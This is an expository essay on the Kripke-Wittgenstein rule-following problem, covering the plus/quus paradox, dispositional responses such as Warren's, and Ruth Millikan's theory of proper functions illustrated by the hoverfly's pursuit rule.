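# Millikan's proper functions and the rule-following problem: can a history of use fix what a rule requires?

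## Kripke's question: what makes "plus" mean addition

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language and mind is the question of what fact makes it true that someone is following one rule rather than another that agrees with it in every case so far. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using the word "plus" as his main example. Kripke presented the argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. Scholars dispute how much of it is Wittgenstein's, so many attribute it to "Kripkenstein".

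The argument's conclusion is that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this intolerable, and much of the literature since 1982 consists of attempts to find the step that fails. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that the kind of purpose a heart or a reflex has, which comes from a history of selection, can settle which rule a creature follows. A related question now arises in machine learning, where developers train a system on finitely many examples and hope that the training fixes the one goal they intended.

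### Plus and quus

Suppose someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If her rule is "add 2", then writing 12 next accords with the rule and writing 13 does not. Similarly, if she means blue by "blue", then calling a ripe tomato "blue" does not accord with what she means. Things can also accord or fail to accord with beliefs and intentions, so an argument about rules also applies to meaning and thought.

Everyone has added only finitely many pairs of numbers. To keep the figures small, imagine that Jones has so far added only numbers below 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. According to the sceptic, Jones has always used "plus" for a function that Kripke named quus:

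x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The two functions agree on every sum Jones has ever done. Both give 110 for 55 + 55, for example. They first differ at 68 and 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If Jones has always meant quus by "plus" and wants to keep using the word the same way, her answer was wrong.

Kripke himself described this story as wild, and his sceptic does not need anyone to believe it. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic's challenge is to name that fact. The choice of 57 does not matter, because for any finite set of past sums, some function agrees with addition on all of them and differs from it elsewhere.

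The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses of "correct". The sceptic agrees that 125 is correct in the arithmetical sense, since it is the sum of 68 and 57, but questions whether it is the right answer given what Jones means by "plus".

### Why perfect memory does not help

The sceptic grants Jones perfect memory of every sum she ever did, along with every thought and feeling that went with it, and complete access to every other fact about her mind and behaviour. She must then point to the fact that makes "addition" the right description of what she meant and "quus" the wrong one. If she still cannot, neither ignorance nor a stubborn opponent explains her failure, and the sceptic concludes that there was no such fact to find.

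The question is therefore what constitutes meaning, not how anyone knows what a person means. Frances, in *Saul Kripke*, uses the example of a boiling kettle. The water boils because of what its molecules are doing, and the facts about the molecules settle the fact that it is boiling. Kripke's sceptic wants to know which lower-level facts settle, in the same way, that Jones means addition. Most commentators read the challenge this way, though Hannah Ginsborg has defended a reading on which it does concern knowledge.

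The sceptic starts with what Jones meant in the past because doubting what words mean now would leave the sceptic no words in which to state the doubt. But if no fact settles what Jones meant then, the same is true of what Jones means now, because the facts available about Jones today are of the same kinds as those available yesterday.

Kripke's puzzle resembles an older one by Nelson Goodman about induction. Goodman defined an artificial colour, "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green before some future time and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which also fits "grue". Goodman asked why this evidence supports the prediction that emeralds will stay green rather than the prediction that they will turn blue. In his puzzle the meanings of "green" and "grue" are fixed and only the future colour of emeralds is unknown, so anyone who could see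 all emeralds at all times would know which prediction was true. A full list of every sum Jones will ever do would not settle whether she means addition by "plus", because the list is finite and some variant of quus fits it.

The difference also explains why Kripke gave little weight to the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity is a reason for preferring one hypothesis to another when both are hypotheses about some fact. The sceptic doubts that there is a fact here for the hypotheses to be about. (David Lewis made a bolder proposal, that addition is in itself a more natural thing to mean than quus.)

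### What an answer has to do

Kripke placed two conditions on any candidate for what makes "plus" mean addition. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu call them the extensionality condition and the normativity condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022).

The extensionality condition requires the fact to pick out the function that gives the right answer in every case. It has to yield 4 for 2 + 2, 125 for 68 + 57, and the correct sum for pairs of numbers too long for anyone to write out. Nearly all parties accept this much. A fact that left some of those cases open would not settle whether Jones means addition or one of its rivals.

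The normativity condition requires the fact to show why Jones is justified in answering 125, so that her answer is more than a leap in the dark. Philosophers disagree about how strong this requirement is. On a strong reading, meaning addition by "plus" obliges Jones to answer 125 whatever her wishes. On a weaker reading, if she wants to use the word in accordance with its meaning, she should answer 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke remarked in a 2021 seminar that he had only the conditional "should" in mind. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, the standard survey of the early debate, took the core of the condition to be that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, and that one must be able to read those conditions off whatever fact a theory proposes. Even the weaker reading rules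 out any fact that only lets us predict what Jones will say.

### Past uses, inner rules and machines

The record of Jones's past sums fails at once. Quus was built to fit it, and infinitely many other functions fit it too.

Jones is more likely to reply that she learned addition as a procedure, not from a list of examples. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the whole. Kripke imagined such an instruction engraved on the mind "as on a slate", and it seems incompatible with quus. The sceptic then asks what Jones meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", where to quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. All of her past counting was also quounting. She can add a second instruction explaining how to apply "count", but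 the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too. In this regress of interpretations, each rule for reading a rule needs another, and the series must stop somewhere at something that does not get its meaning from an instruction.

Mental pictures do not settle what a word means either. Jones might call up an image of green whenever she uses the word "green" and apply the word to anything of the same colour. But the image is as much a sample of grue as of green, and "the same colour" is as open to reinterpretation as "count" was. Millikan concluded from these cases that nothing that comes before the mind, whether a word, a picture or a feeling, determines its own use. Kripke also considered the view that meaning addition is a basic state of its own kind, which cannot be reduced to anything else. He thought this view desperate, because it leaves the nature of the state a mystery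 and does not explain how a finite state of mind could cover infinitely many cases. Several later philosophers have nevertheless defended a view of this kind.

Wright (2012) distinguishes the question "which rule did I follow?" from "what does the rule I grasp require of me here?" and suggests that Wittgenstein's regress concerns the second. Even if Jones had the rule for addition in mind, she would still have to get from the rule to the answer 125, and she could never do so if every step required an interpretation. An adequate answer to Kripke should therefore explain how someone can conform to a rule without first consulting a statement of it.

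An adding machine seems to offer just that, because it runs without interpreting anything. Perhaps Jones means addition because she is, or has in her head, a machine that embodies the addition function. Kripke replied that "machine" can mean two things. If it means a program or a diagram on paper, it is one more set of symbols, and the sceptic can ask how to read them. If it means a physical object of metal or nerve cells, the object is finite. It accepts numbers only up to some length and wears out after some number of operations, so its actual outputs match both addition and countless other functions over a limited range. It can also break down. Suppose a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57. We would call this a fault, but a machine that computes quus is working properly when it shows 5. As Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*, whether an output is a fault depends on which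 program the machine is running, and that is the point at issue.

We settle which function a shop-bought calculator computes by asking what its designers intended. This only moves the problem, because the sceptic will ask what makes their intentions concern addition. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, a reply to Kripke, Stabler sums up the charge that we have no noncircular ground for holding that a physical system realises a given function with an infinite domain. The argument also applies to better calculators, which handle longer numbers and fail less often but are still finite and breakable.

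### Dispositions

Jones's dispositions are a more promising candidate than her past behaviour. A disposition is what a person or system would in fact do in given circumstances, right or wrong. Jones was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her, just as salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Her past behaviour covers only the sums she happened to do, but her dispositions cover many more, including quite a few where quus wrongly predicts her answer. According to the simple dispositional theory of meaning, Jones means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke spent more pages on this theory than on any other candidate and raised three problems for it.

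Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in, and others would take her more than her lifetime to add, so she has no disposition to give their sums. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could manage and gives 5 for all other pairs, and her dispositions will fit this new function exactly as well as they fit addition.

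Simon Blackburn answered in 1984 that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a similar way. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though no one will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian later pointed out that we can imagine the glass breaking there without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones adding numbers with more digits than there are atoms, we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat the world chess champion, so what she would do with it tells us little about the dispositions she actually has.

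People are disposed to make mistakes, sometimes regularly. Suppose Smith never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, Smith adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds the two remaining 1s, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if what Smith means depends on what Smith is disposed to answer, we have to say that Smith means a different function, addition without carrying, and computes it perfectly. Including Smith's dispositions to correct the answer later doesn't solve the problem because, as Millikan observes, people are also disposed to miscorrect themselves and to accept miscorrection from others.

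**Normativity.** The fact that Jones would say 125 does not imply that she should. Kripke illustrated this with a sign, "\*", to which a speaker attaches no meaning. If someone asks her for "68 \* 57", she will say whatever number comes into her head. Assuming that her brain is deterministic, there is one particular number she would say in those circumstances, so her disposition with "\*" is as definite as her disposition with "+". Yet no answer to "68 \* 57" is right or wrong. Since a definite disposition can exist without a standard of correctness, something besides the disposition must supply the standard for "+".

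The error and normativity problems both arise because the dispositional theory uses what the speaker would do as the performance and also as the standard for judging it.

### Warren's repair and its critics

Defenders of dispositions have tried to select the ones that matter. The most discussed recent attempt is Jared Warren's "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020). Warren answers the finitude problem by pointing out that people add long numbers column by column, and each column takes only a small sum such as 1 + 3. Jones may die before she finishes a very long addition, but she is disposed to add each individual column correctly. Warren treats these small dispositions, chained together, as a "composite" disposition to give the sum. Guardo rejects Warren's theory as a whole in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), but finds this part of it promising. It works only if the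 small dispositions are free of error, or at least have their errors marked as such, so it depends on solving the second problem, that of error.

Warren places three restrictions on the dispositions that determine what Jones means by "plus". The situation must be normal, so that nothing inside or outside Jones, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or strange fumes in the room, interferes with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition must be general, which means that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It must also be stable, which means that the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as she repeats the problem. On Warren's account, Jones means addition if her general and stable dispositions in normal situations are to give the sum. When she forgets to carry in the seventeenth column late one night, she has made a mistake, because she reliably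 carries there in normal situations.

Warren's account handles slips well, but it deals less well with Smith, who never carries even when sober and rested. Smith's disposition to answer 28 is general, stable and present in normal situations, so by Warren's definition Smith does not mean addition. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes the same point with trees. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may call both "elms" on a clear day with nothing interfering. We would say she misapplies the word, but on Warren's account she seems to mean "elm or beech".

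Berg also applies the sceptic's method to the idea of stability. In Berg's example, Jones answers 68 + 57 repeatedly, always with 125. "Temporal quaddition" is the function that follows quus on attempts whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and addition on all the others. If Jones means temporal quaddition, her answers on the prime-numbered attempts are errors. But primes make up a quarter of the first hundred attempts and under 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. By the test of stability, her dispositions therefore fit temporal quaddition as well as they fit addition. Warren could rule this out by requiring that a speaker in normal situations never departs from the function she means. But he concedes that errors can happen even in those situations, and under the stricter rule a single unexplained slip would change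 what she meant.

These cases reflect a disagreement about what the problem of error is. Warren looks for conditions in which errors become rare. Berg replies that the sceptic wants to know what makes an answer an error in the first place, and that counting rare answers can't settle this. Guardo makes a related objection. Jones has some dispositions when she is tired and others when she is fresh, and both sets are really hers. We need a reason to think the fresh ones fix what her words mean, and it would be circular to answer that they give the right results. Guardo argues that Warren has shown at most that *if* the dispositions of clear-headed people fix meaning, then our words mean roughly what we thought they did.

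Miller and Sultanescu add, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the description of normal situations would have to exclude infinitely many rival functions, and they doubt that it can do so without mentioning what Jones means. This objection is weaker than the others. A fact about molecules can make it true that a kettle is boiling even if the description of the molecules never mentions boiling, and a defender of Warren may say that dispositions can make it true that Jones means addition in the same way. The defender must then explain why these dispositions yield addition in particular, which is again Guardo's question. Millikan must answer it too, as must anyone who explains meaning in other terms.

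One detail of Warren's theory brings it closer to Millikan's approach. Jones would answer differently in a room without oxygen, so Warren has to explain why the presence of oxygen doesn't count as interference. According to Berg, Warren appeals to the situations in which people's general cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Human beings evolved in air, so air is normal. The theory then no longer rests on present dispositions alone, because a fact about the past determines which of them count.

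Kripke divided replies to the sceptic into two kinds. A straight solution shows that the doubt was unfounded by naming a fact that makes one rule the one meant. A sceptical solution grants that there is no such fact and tries to justify ordinary talk of meaning without it, as Kripke's Wittgenstein does by appealing to agreement within a community. Millikan offers a straight solution. She accepts Kripke's case against dispositions and concludes that what is missing is a standard from which a person's dispositions can diverge. She suggests that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose, and that someone whose dispositions depart from the rule has failed in that purpose.

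## What a proper function is

An appeal to purpose will not answer Kripke's sceptic if the purpose is something a person has in mind, because the sceptic can reinterpret that too. Millikan needs purposes that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. She calls such a purpose a "proper function", and her examples of things that have one include hearts, reflexes and mating displays. She defines the term over two chapters of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a short version.

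Roughly, a proper function is an effect that earlier items of a kind had and that helps explain why items of that kind exist today. For example, a proper function of the heart is to pump blood. In a later paper, *Biofunctions*, Millikan explains that she meant "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". A proper function belongs to the item itself and need not be good for anyone.

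Millikan offers this as a theoretical definition, like the chemist's statement that water is H2O. It describes what functions turn out to be, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, knew what the heart was for without knowing anything about natural selection. Neander (1991) defends a similar historical definition but disagrees with Millikan about method, because she thinks the analysis of concepts has an important place in the philosophy of science.

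### Copying and its effects

The definition starts from copying, which Millikan calls reproduction. One thing is a reproduction of another if they share some property, a law explains why they share it, and the later thing has the property because the earlier one had it. A photocopy is a reproduction in this sense, and so is a word that a child picks up from her parents. The lecture handout *Meaning naturalised* (2019) takes a less obvious case, mass-produced goods, from Millikan's book. Two identical kettles from one factory are both copies of a prototype, but they are not copies of each other, since changing one would not have changed the other.

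Things that descend from the same model by copying form a family. Genes form families in this way, and so do the written and spoken instances of the word "green". A child's heart, however, is not strictly a copy of her mother's, because an injury to the mother's heart would not have changed the child's. The child inherits copies of her parents' genes, and the genes build a heart. Millikan therefore allows "higher-order" families, whose members are made by copied producers that have the function of making such things.

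With copying and families in place, the basic definition is short. Leaving out some refinements, an item A has F as a direct proper function if:

- A comes from earlier items by copying, directly or through copied producers;
- some of those earlier items did F, partly because of the properties that later items copied from them;
- A exists partly because they did F.

Every heart that has pumped blood has also made a thumping sound, so the two effects are equally regular. But pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children, which helps explain why there are still genes that build hearts. The sound did not help them survive. Doctors now use it to diagnose disease, which sometimes saves lives, but this practice is far too recent to explain why people have hearts. Pumping is therefore a proper function of the heart under the third condition, and thumping is not.

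In *Biofunctions*, Millikan notes that a loose version of the definition covers too many things. In any natural cycle, each stage helps to bring about its own next occurrence, as rain feeds the rivers and seas from which later rain comes. She therefore adds that the effect must have made a difference between items that had it and competitors that did not. Hearts that pumped well did better than hearts that pumped badly, whereas rain had no competitors. Buller observes that some versions of the theory leave selection out, and cites Millikan's 1989 wording as an example. Millikan later endorsed the stricter version, which requires competitors.

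A proper function need not be something that items of a kind usually, or even often, do. In an example from the 1984 book, the function of a sperm is to fertilise an ovum. Nearly all sperm die without reaching one, but sperm exist now because a few earlier ones succeeded. Similarly, most performances of a mating display may fail to attract a mate, though that is the display's function.

### Normal explanations and normal conditions

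A normal explanation describes how earlier items performed a function on the occasions that led to reproduction. For the heart, it describes how the muscle contracts in rhythm and how valves keep the blood moving in one direction. Normal conditions are the circumstances this explanation has to mention, such as a supply of oxygen to the muscle. For a sperm, they include an ovum within reach. Most sperm never encounter their normal conditions, so normal conditions need not be typical.

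The appeal to history also answers the question that Warren's theory left open, of what makes a situation normal. Millikan had pressed the same question in 1989 with a mouse called Amos. Amos is disposed to get away from cats, but not under water, or at 1000 degrees Fahrenheit, or just after swallowing cyanide. Anyone who wants to describe his purposes by his dispositions must exclude such conditions, and the obvious ways of doing so fail:

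- If normal conditions are those in which Amos works properly, the account is circular, because it was supposed to explain what working properly is.
- If they are average conditions, the average over the whole universe is nearly empty space at nearly absolute zero. The average for mice is no better. If somebody threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, his main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode.
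- If they are the best conditions for mice, they include a world without cats.

Millikan concludes that normal conditions for a mouse must be something like the conditions in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive. This explains why being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse.

An item can produce the right effect without doing so in the normal way. A damaged heart can still circulate blood with the help of an artificial pacemaker, but the normal explanation of how hearts pump does not involve a battery. The definition of a proper function therefore lets us check separately whether an item produced the effect and whether it did so as its ancestors did.

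### How something can malfunction

Suppose a baby has a heart so malformed that it cannot pump. We call it a defective heart, but we would not call a kidney defective for failing to pump. Millikan asks what puts the malformed heart in the same category as working ones. The fact that typical hearts pump does not explain why an atypical one belongs to the category. Resemblance does not explain it either, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and scratches left by a glacier may have the shape of the word "green" without being a word.

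For Millikan, the baby's heart belongs with other hearts because of where it came from. Genes whose function is to build hearts built it, through a process close to the one that built working hearts in the past. That history gives the heart the function of pumping, and because the history does not depend on what the heart can do now, it has this function even if it never pumps.

The phrase "close to" is vague, and Millikan accepts that if development goes badly enough, there may be no fact about whether the resulting lump of tissue is a heart. But this vagueness comes from a partial failure of the process that produced the organ, so a sound oar that snaps or a healthy heart that stops for lack of oxygen is not a borderline case. The healthy heart also illustrates a second way to fail, in which nothing is wrong with the item but the normal conditions are missing.

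This may seem circular, since the organ is a heart because of its function and has its function because it is a heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg's reply that biologists can first trace a line of organs from parents to offspring through the mechanisms of inheritance, and then ask where along that line there was selection for pumping. Neither step requires them to know beforehand what the organ is for.

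The same procedure applies to functions that lapse. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but selection for flight stopped long ago in their line, so their flippers no longer have the function of flying. Some philosophers build this into the definition by counting only recent selection. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru thinks the matter is less simple. Flight in the distant past is still one of the causes of an ostrich's wings, and a theory that explains functions by causes should explain why that cause no longer counts. Millikan prefers not to say exactly when a function ends. This dispute does not put the heart's function in doubt.

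### Functions that come from a producer

The basic definition covers only items with ancestors that had the effect in question. To cover new items, Millikan adds derived proper functions, which an item gets from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reconstructs the general form. An item D has F as a derived proper function if:

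- the mechanism that produced D has both the production of items like D and F among its proper functions;
- the mechanism achieves F by first producing such an item;
- it produced D in a way that at least approximates the normal explanation of how it produces such items.

The simplest illustration of a derived function is a chameleon's colouring, assuming that its colour changes serve as camouflage. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal by matching the background. When the chameleon sits on a background that no ancestor ever sat on, the mechanism may produce an entirely new pattern, which still has the function of hiding the chameleon. If the mechanism wrongly turns the skin green on a brown branch, the green skin also has that function but cannot perform it. Millikan uses derived functions to extend her account to learned behaviour and human intentions.

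### Dispositions and causal roles

A thing can have a function without being disposed to perform it, and it can be disposed to do something that is not its function. A malformed heart has the function of pumping even if it has no disposition to pump, and a healthy heart is disposed to thump although thumping is not its function. An effect becomes a proper function by helping to explain why the things that produce it were reproduced, even if it seldom occurred. This makes a proper function different from a record of past behaviour, since a heart's record includes thumping as well as pumping, and most sperm never fertilise an egg.

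The main rival account, given in *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975), leaves history out. According to Cummins, scientists often explain what a complicated system can do by breaking that ability down into simpler abilities of its parts. We can explain how an assembly line makes a product, for example, by describing what happens at each station. On this account, a part's function is the ability that the explanation assigns to it. The heart functions as a pump in the explanation of how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body.

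On this account, a part has a function only if it can perform that function. If the function of something is to pump, Cummins writes, "it must be capable of pumping". The malformed heart therefore lacks the function of pumping. Cummins knows that people say a useless safety device has the function of preventing accidents, but he treats this as a remark about what its designer intended. He considers such intentions irrelevant to the kind of explanation he has in mind.

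Functions in Cummins's sense are also relative to the ability someone wants to explain. He considers an account of the circulatory system's noise in which the heart contributes the throbbing. He says this account explains little, because the noises of the parts are hardly simpler than the noise of the whole, but he concedes that this is a matter of degree. In this sense of function, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned.

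In *Biofunctions*, Millikan develops the point with a washing machine. The machine can wash clothes, but it can also rattle the dishes in the cupboard, and it might get clothes clean with its motor off if the floor shook in the right way. The person analysing the machine has to decide which of these abilities belong to the system under study and which changes count as damage, because the machine itself does not settle either question. Kripke's calculator raises the same difficulty, because someone analysing its parts can treat it as a broken adding machine or as a working quus machine.

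Millikan does not dispute Cummins's account of how a system works, but her own account explains why the system's parts are there. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, connects the two accounts by treating a trait's proper functions as the roles it plays in a Cummins-style explanation of its ancestors' fitness.

Cummins, however, denied that an organ's effects explain its presence. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, which pumps out excess water. Marine species have one too, although they have no excess water to remove. Cummins inferred that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whether or not the vacuole is useful. If genes were the whole explanation for why organisms have their organs, no organ would satisfy the third condition of Millikan's definition.

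Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. The genes explain why this organism grew a vacuole, but neither the organism nor its genes would exist if certain ancestors' vacuoles had not helped them survive. This answer seems sufficient because her definition requires only that the past effects be among the causes of the present item. In the marine species, the function may have changed or lapsed, as with the penguin's flippers.

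### Wright's formula and designers' purposes

In the 1970s, before Millikan, Larry Wright (not the Wright who wrote on Wittgenstein's regress) proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This formula is broader than Millikan's definition, and it includes cases that nobody would call functions. Suppose a man grips a pole, and his grip causes electricity to run through him, which prevents him from letting go. His grip continues because it conducts electricity, so by the formula conducting electricity is its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright conceded the problem in 2010 and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive one.

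Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts another case from Christopher Boorse, an early critic of Wright. A small rock in a stream holds up a larger one and would wash away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but holding it up isn't its function. Millikan's definition excludes both the grip and the rock because neither is a copy of earlier items that had the same effect. Each is a single thing that keeps itself in place. Some recent theories drop the copying requirement, so they have to exclude the rock another way. *Functions and populations* (2024) counts effects that help things persist, but only within a population whose members affect one another's chances.

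Wright's formula also has trouble with malfunction. It requires that Z actually result from X, so it is unclear how a heart that cannot pump could have the function of pumping. Millikan adds that Wright's "because", unlike hers, does not simply refer to past causes.

A proper function does not require a designer. Tools get their functions from the people who make them, so a can opener that has never opened a can is still a can opener. But Millikan treats these functions as derived from the makers' intentions, and argues that those intentions have proper functions of their own, which agree with what the makers consciously intend. When Kripke's sceptic asks what makes a calculator's designers intend addition, Millikan can refer to the history of the mechanisms with which people form intentions, which traces back to selection and so to a process that involves no intention.

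### A standard that performance can miss

Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. This is a mistake only if your representation is of cats alone, and not also of cat-like pieces of paper. A theory on which a representation is about whatever causes it would include the paper in its content, and so would imply that you made no mistake. The dispositional theory of "plus" had the same fault, because it implied that Smith, who never carries, was making no mistake.

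An item's proper function is what it is for, which can differ from what it does. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use this distinction to explain what representations are about, and so what would make them false. Millikan calls functions normative, but she uses "norm" for any measure from which actual things can depart, and a malformed heart has violated no duty. Kripke's condition that meaning should justify an answer may demand more than this. Still, the standard set by a function does not change with what the item happens to do. If the purpose of Smith's additions is to give the sum, Smith can mean addition and get it wrong every time, just as a sperm can be for fertilising an ovum and never reach one.

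## The hoverfly argument: how a purpose can single out a rule

A heart has a purpose that it can fail to fulfil, though we would not normally say that it follows a rule. In her 1990 paper, Millikan argues that having such a purpose and following a rule are closely related. She first argues that meaning something by a word is a case of having a purpose, then that people's purposes ultimately rest on purposes of the kind hearts have. Finally, she argues that a purpose of this kind can single out one rule even when another fits the same history. Her main example is the way a male hoverfly chases females.

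### Purposes that nobody has stated

If Jones means addition by "plus", then on Millikan's account her purpose when she meets the word is to give the sum. If she answers 5 to 68 + 57, her answer is wrong because she has failed to do what she was trying to do.

Jones may have this purpose in mind as a statement, such as "give the sum". But the case of "count" and "quount" showed that a statement can be read in more than one way. For the statement to guide her, she has to read it in one of those ways, and reading it that way is a further purpose. *Response to Kripke* (2020), a course handout on Millikan's paper, sets out this regress with Kripke's own functions. To achieve her purpose of adding, Jones needs the further purpose of following plus rather than quus. If she also has to represent that further purpose to herself, she needs a third purpose to settle how to read that representation,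 and so on without end.

Kripke's sceptic uses this regress to show that no instruction in the mind can settle what Jones means. Millikan concludes from it that if people have purposes at all, they must have some that nobody represents, which she calls unexpressed purposes. Because "intend" suggests a purpose that someone is thinking about, she uses the old verb "to purpose" instead, and says that a creature "purposes" to do something.

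The regress shows only what sort of fact a straight solution should appeal to. It does not refute the sceptic, who could accept it and deny that anyone has purposes. Millikan still has to show that unexpressed purposes exist and can distinguish one rule from another.

Millikan does not look for something in Jones's consciousness that would justify the answer 125, though Kripke often writes as if nothing else could justify it. She replies that if the justification had to be in consciousness, nobody would have thought of dispositions as a possible solution, since they are not in consciousness either.

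In *Rule-Following II*, a survey of recent work, Reiland (2024) gives a separate reason to expect the demand for guidance to stop somewhere. Using a word with its meaning is normally an intentional action, so we can ask what guides the speaker. But anyone who acts intentionally must already represent something, so the mind's most basic representing cannot be an intentional action. Reiland concludes that the demand for guidance applies to using words but not to this basic representing. This supports Millikan in ending the regress with something other than another instruction, but she must still explain how words guide their users.

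The next premise is that unexpressed purposes are biological, meaning that they are proper functions like those of the heart or the eyeblink reflex. Millikan's main argument for this starts from the elaborate mechanisms humans have for forming beliefs, desires and concepts, which lead up to forming intentions and acting on them. If intentions were not a kind of biological purpose, these mechanisms would produce them only as an accidental by-product of systems that evolved to do something else, and she asks what that could be.

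This is more a challenge to her opponents than a proof. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, a reply to one of her later books, accepts that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful *only because* they have those functions. On this view, a person's intentions are purposeful in a way that we cannot reduce to the evolutionary purposes of the person's brain.

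The objection reveals a real gap, since a thing can have a function without all of its purposefulness coming from that function. But someone who rejects Millikan's premise for this reason still has to explain to Kripke's sceptic what makes Jones's purpose concern plus rather than quus. If the answer is that Jones represents it that way, the regress starts again.

### Three ways of conforming to a rule

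Millikan distinguishes three ways in which someone's behaviour can conform to a rule:

- It can merely coincide with the rule. All of Jones's past sums coincide with quus, for example.
- The person can purposefully follow an expressed rule, as when a cook reads a recipe and carries out the steps.
- The person can purposefully conform to an unexpressed rule.

Because of the regress, following a recipe depends on conforming to unexpressed rules about how to read it. We therefore need to explain how purposeful conformity to an unexpressed rule differs from coincidence.

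Millikan calls this kind of conformity a competence. A competence is an ability to conform to a rule, and the ability must rest on a purpose and work in the way that explained past successes. In her theory of functions, this means that the behaviour must have a normal explanation.

A competence differs from a disposition. Millikan is disposed to fall if nothing holds her up, but falling is not a competence of hers, because it serves no purpose of hers. Conversely, someone who knows how to sharpen a drill bit may fail because her hands are cold, because the only grindstone is an unfamiliar kind, or because somebody keeps bumping her elbow. Two people may both know how to do it, but with different tools, so each fails where the other succeeds. There is therefore no single set of conditions in which a person must succeed to count as knowing how.

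### How a male hoverfly chooses his course

Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any passing female. They also chase pebbles, midges and distant birds. Millikan takes her facts about these chases from a 1978 study by the biologists Collett and Land.

Collett and Land found that the male does not fly towards the place where he sees his target. He turns away from it and accelerates in a straight line that should bring the two of them together. Three regularities make it possible for him to choose this line from a single glimpse:

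- Female hoverflies are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about the same distance, roughly 0.7 metres.
- They cruise at about 8 metres per second.
- He accelerates at a constant rate of 30 to 35 metres per second squared.

Given a fixed distance and a fixed speed, the rate at which the female's image crosses his eye depends on the direction in which she is flying. If she is coming straight at him, the image does not move sideways at all. If she is flying at right angles to his line of sight, it moves at about 650° per second, which is the maximum. The image therefore carries enough information for him to choose a course, and the rule that Collett and Land found is simple:

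turn = image angle − (angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

The image angle is how far the target appears from straight ahead, and the angular velocity is how many degrees the image moves per second. Adding 180° leaves the fly facing the same way as subtracting 180°, so we can use whichever gives the shorter turn.

In Millikan's example, the image is at 60° and has an angular velocity of 100° per second. If we count clockwise as positive, the target is to the fly's right and its image is moving further to the right. The rule gives

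60° − 10° − 180° = −130°

so he should turn 130° to the left.

The geometry explains why this turn works. At the distance and speed given above, an image moving at 100° per second comes from a female flying only about 9° off a direct line to the male. After his turn he is flying almost parallel to her. She overtakes him, but because he is still accelerating, he catches up with her about 0.4 seconds after setting off. The rule's heading is less than 2° from the ideal one for catching her.

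The fly very probably doesn't calculate any of this, which is why Millikan chose the example. The male fly has an inherited mechanism that connects his eyes to his flight muscles. Mechanisms of this kind spread partly because they made males turn as the rule requires, which brought them to females. Producing these turns is therefore a proper function of the mechanism, and conforming to the rule is one of the fly's biological purposes. Millikan calls the rule proximal because it concerns only what happens at the fly's eye, although following it serves a distal rule about catching females.

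The mechanism also makes the male dart about conspicuously, which attracts predators, and causes characteristic patterns to move across his retina as he turns. Like the thumping of the heart, these effects do not help explain why the mechanism survived, so they are not among its purposes.

The distinction between coinciding with a rule and being competent at it also applies to the fly. If a gust of wind happens to blow him round to the correct heading, he has coincided with the rule but shown no competence, because his nerves and muscles did not produce the turn in the normal way. A young male that has never chased anything already has the purpose of conforming to the rule. A blind male has the same purpose, just as a malformed heart still has the function of pumping.

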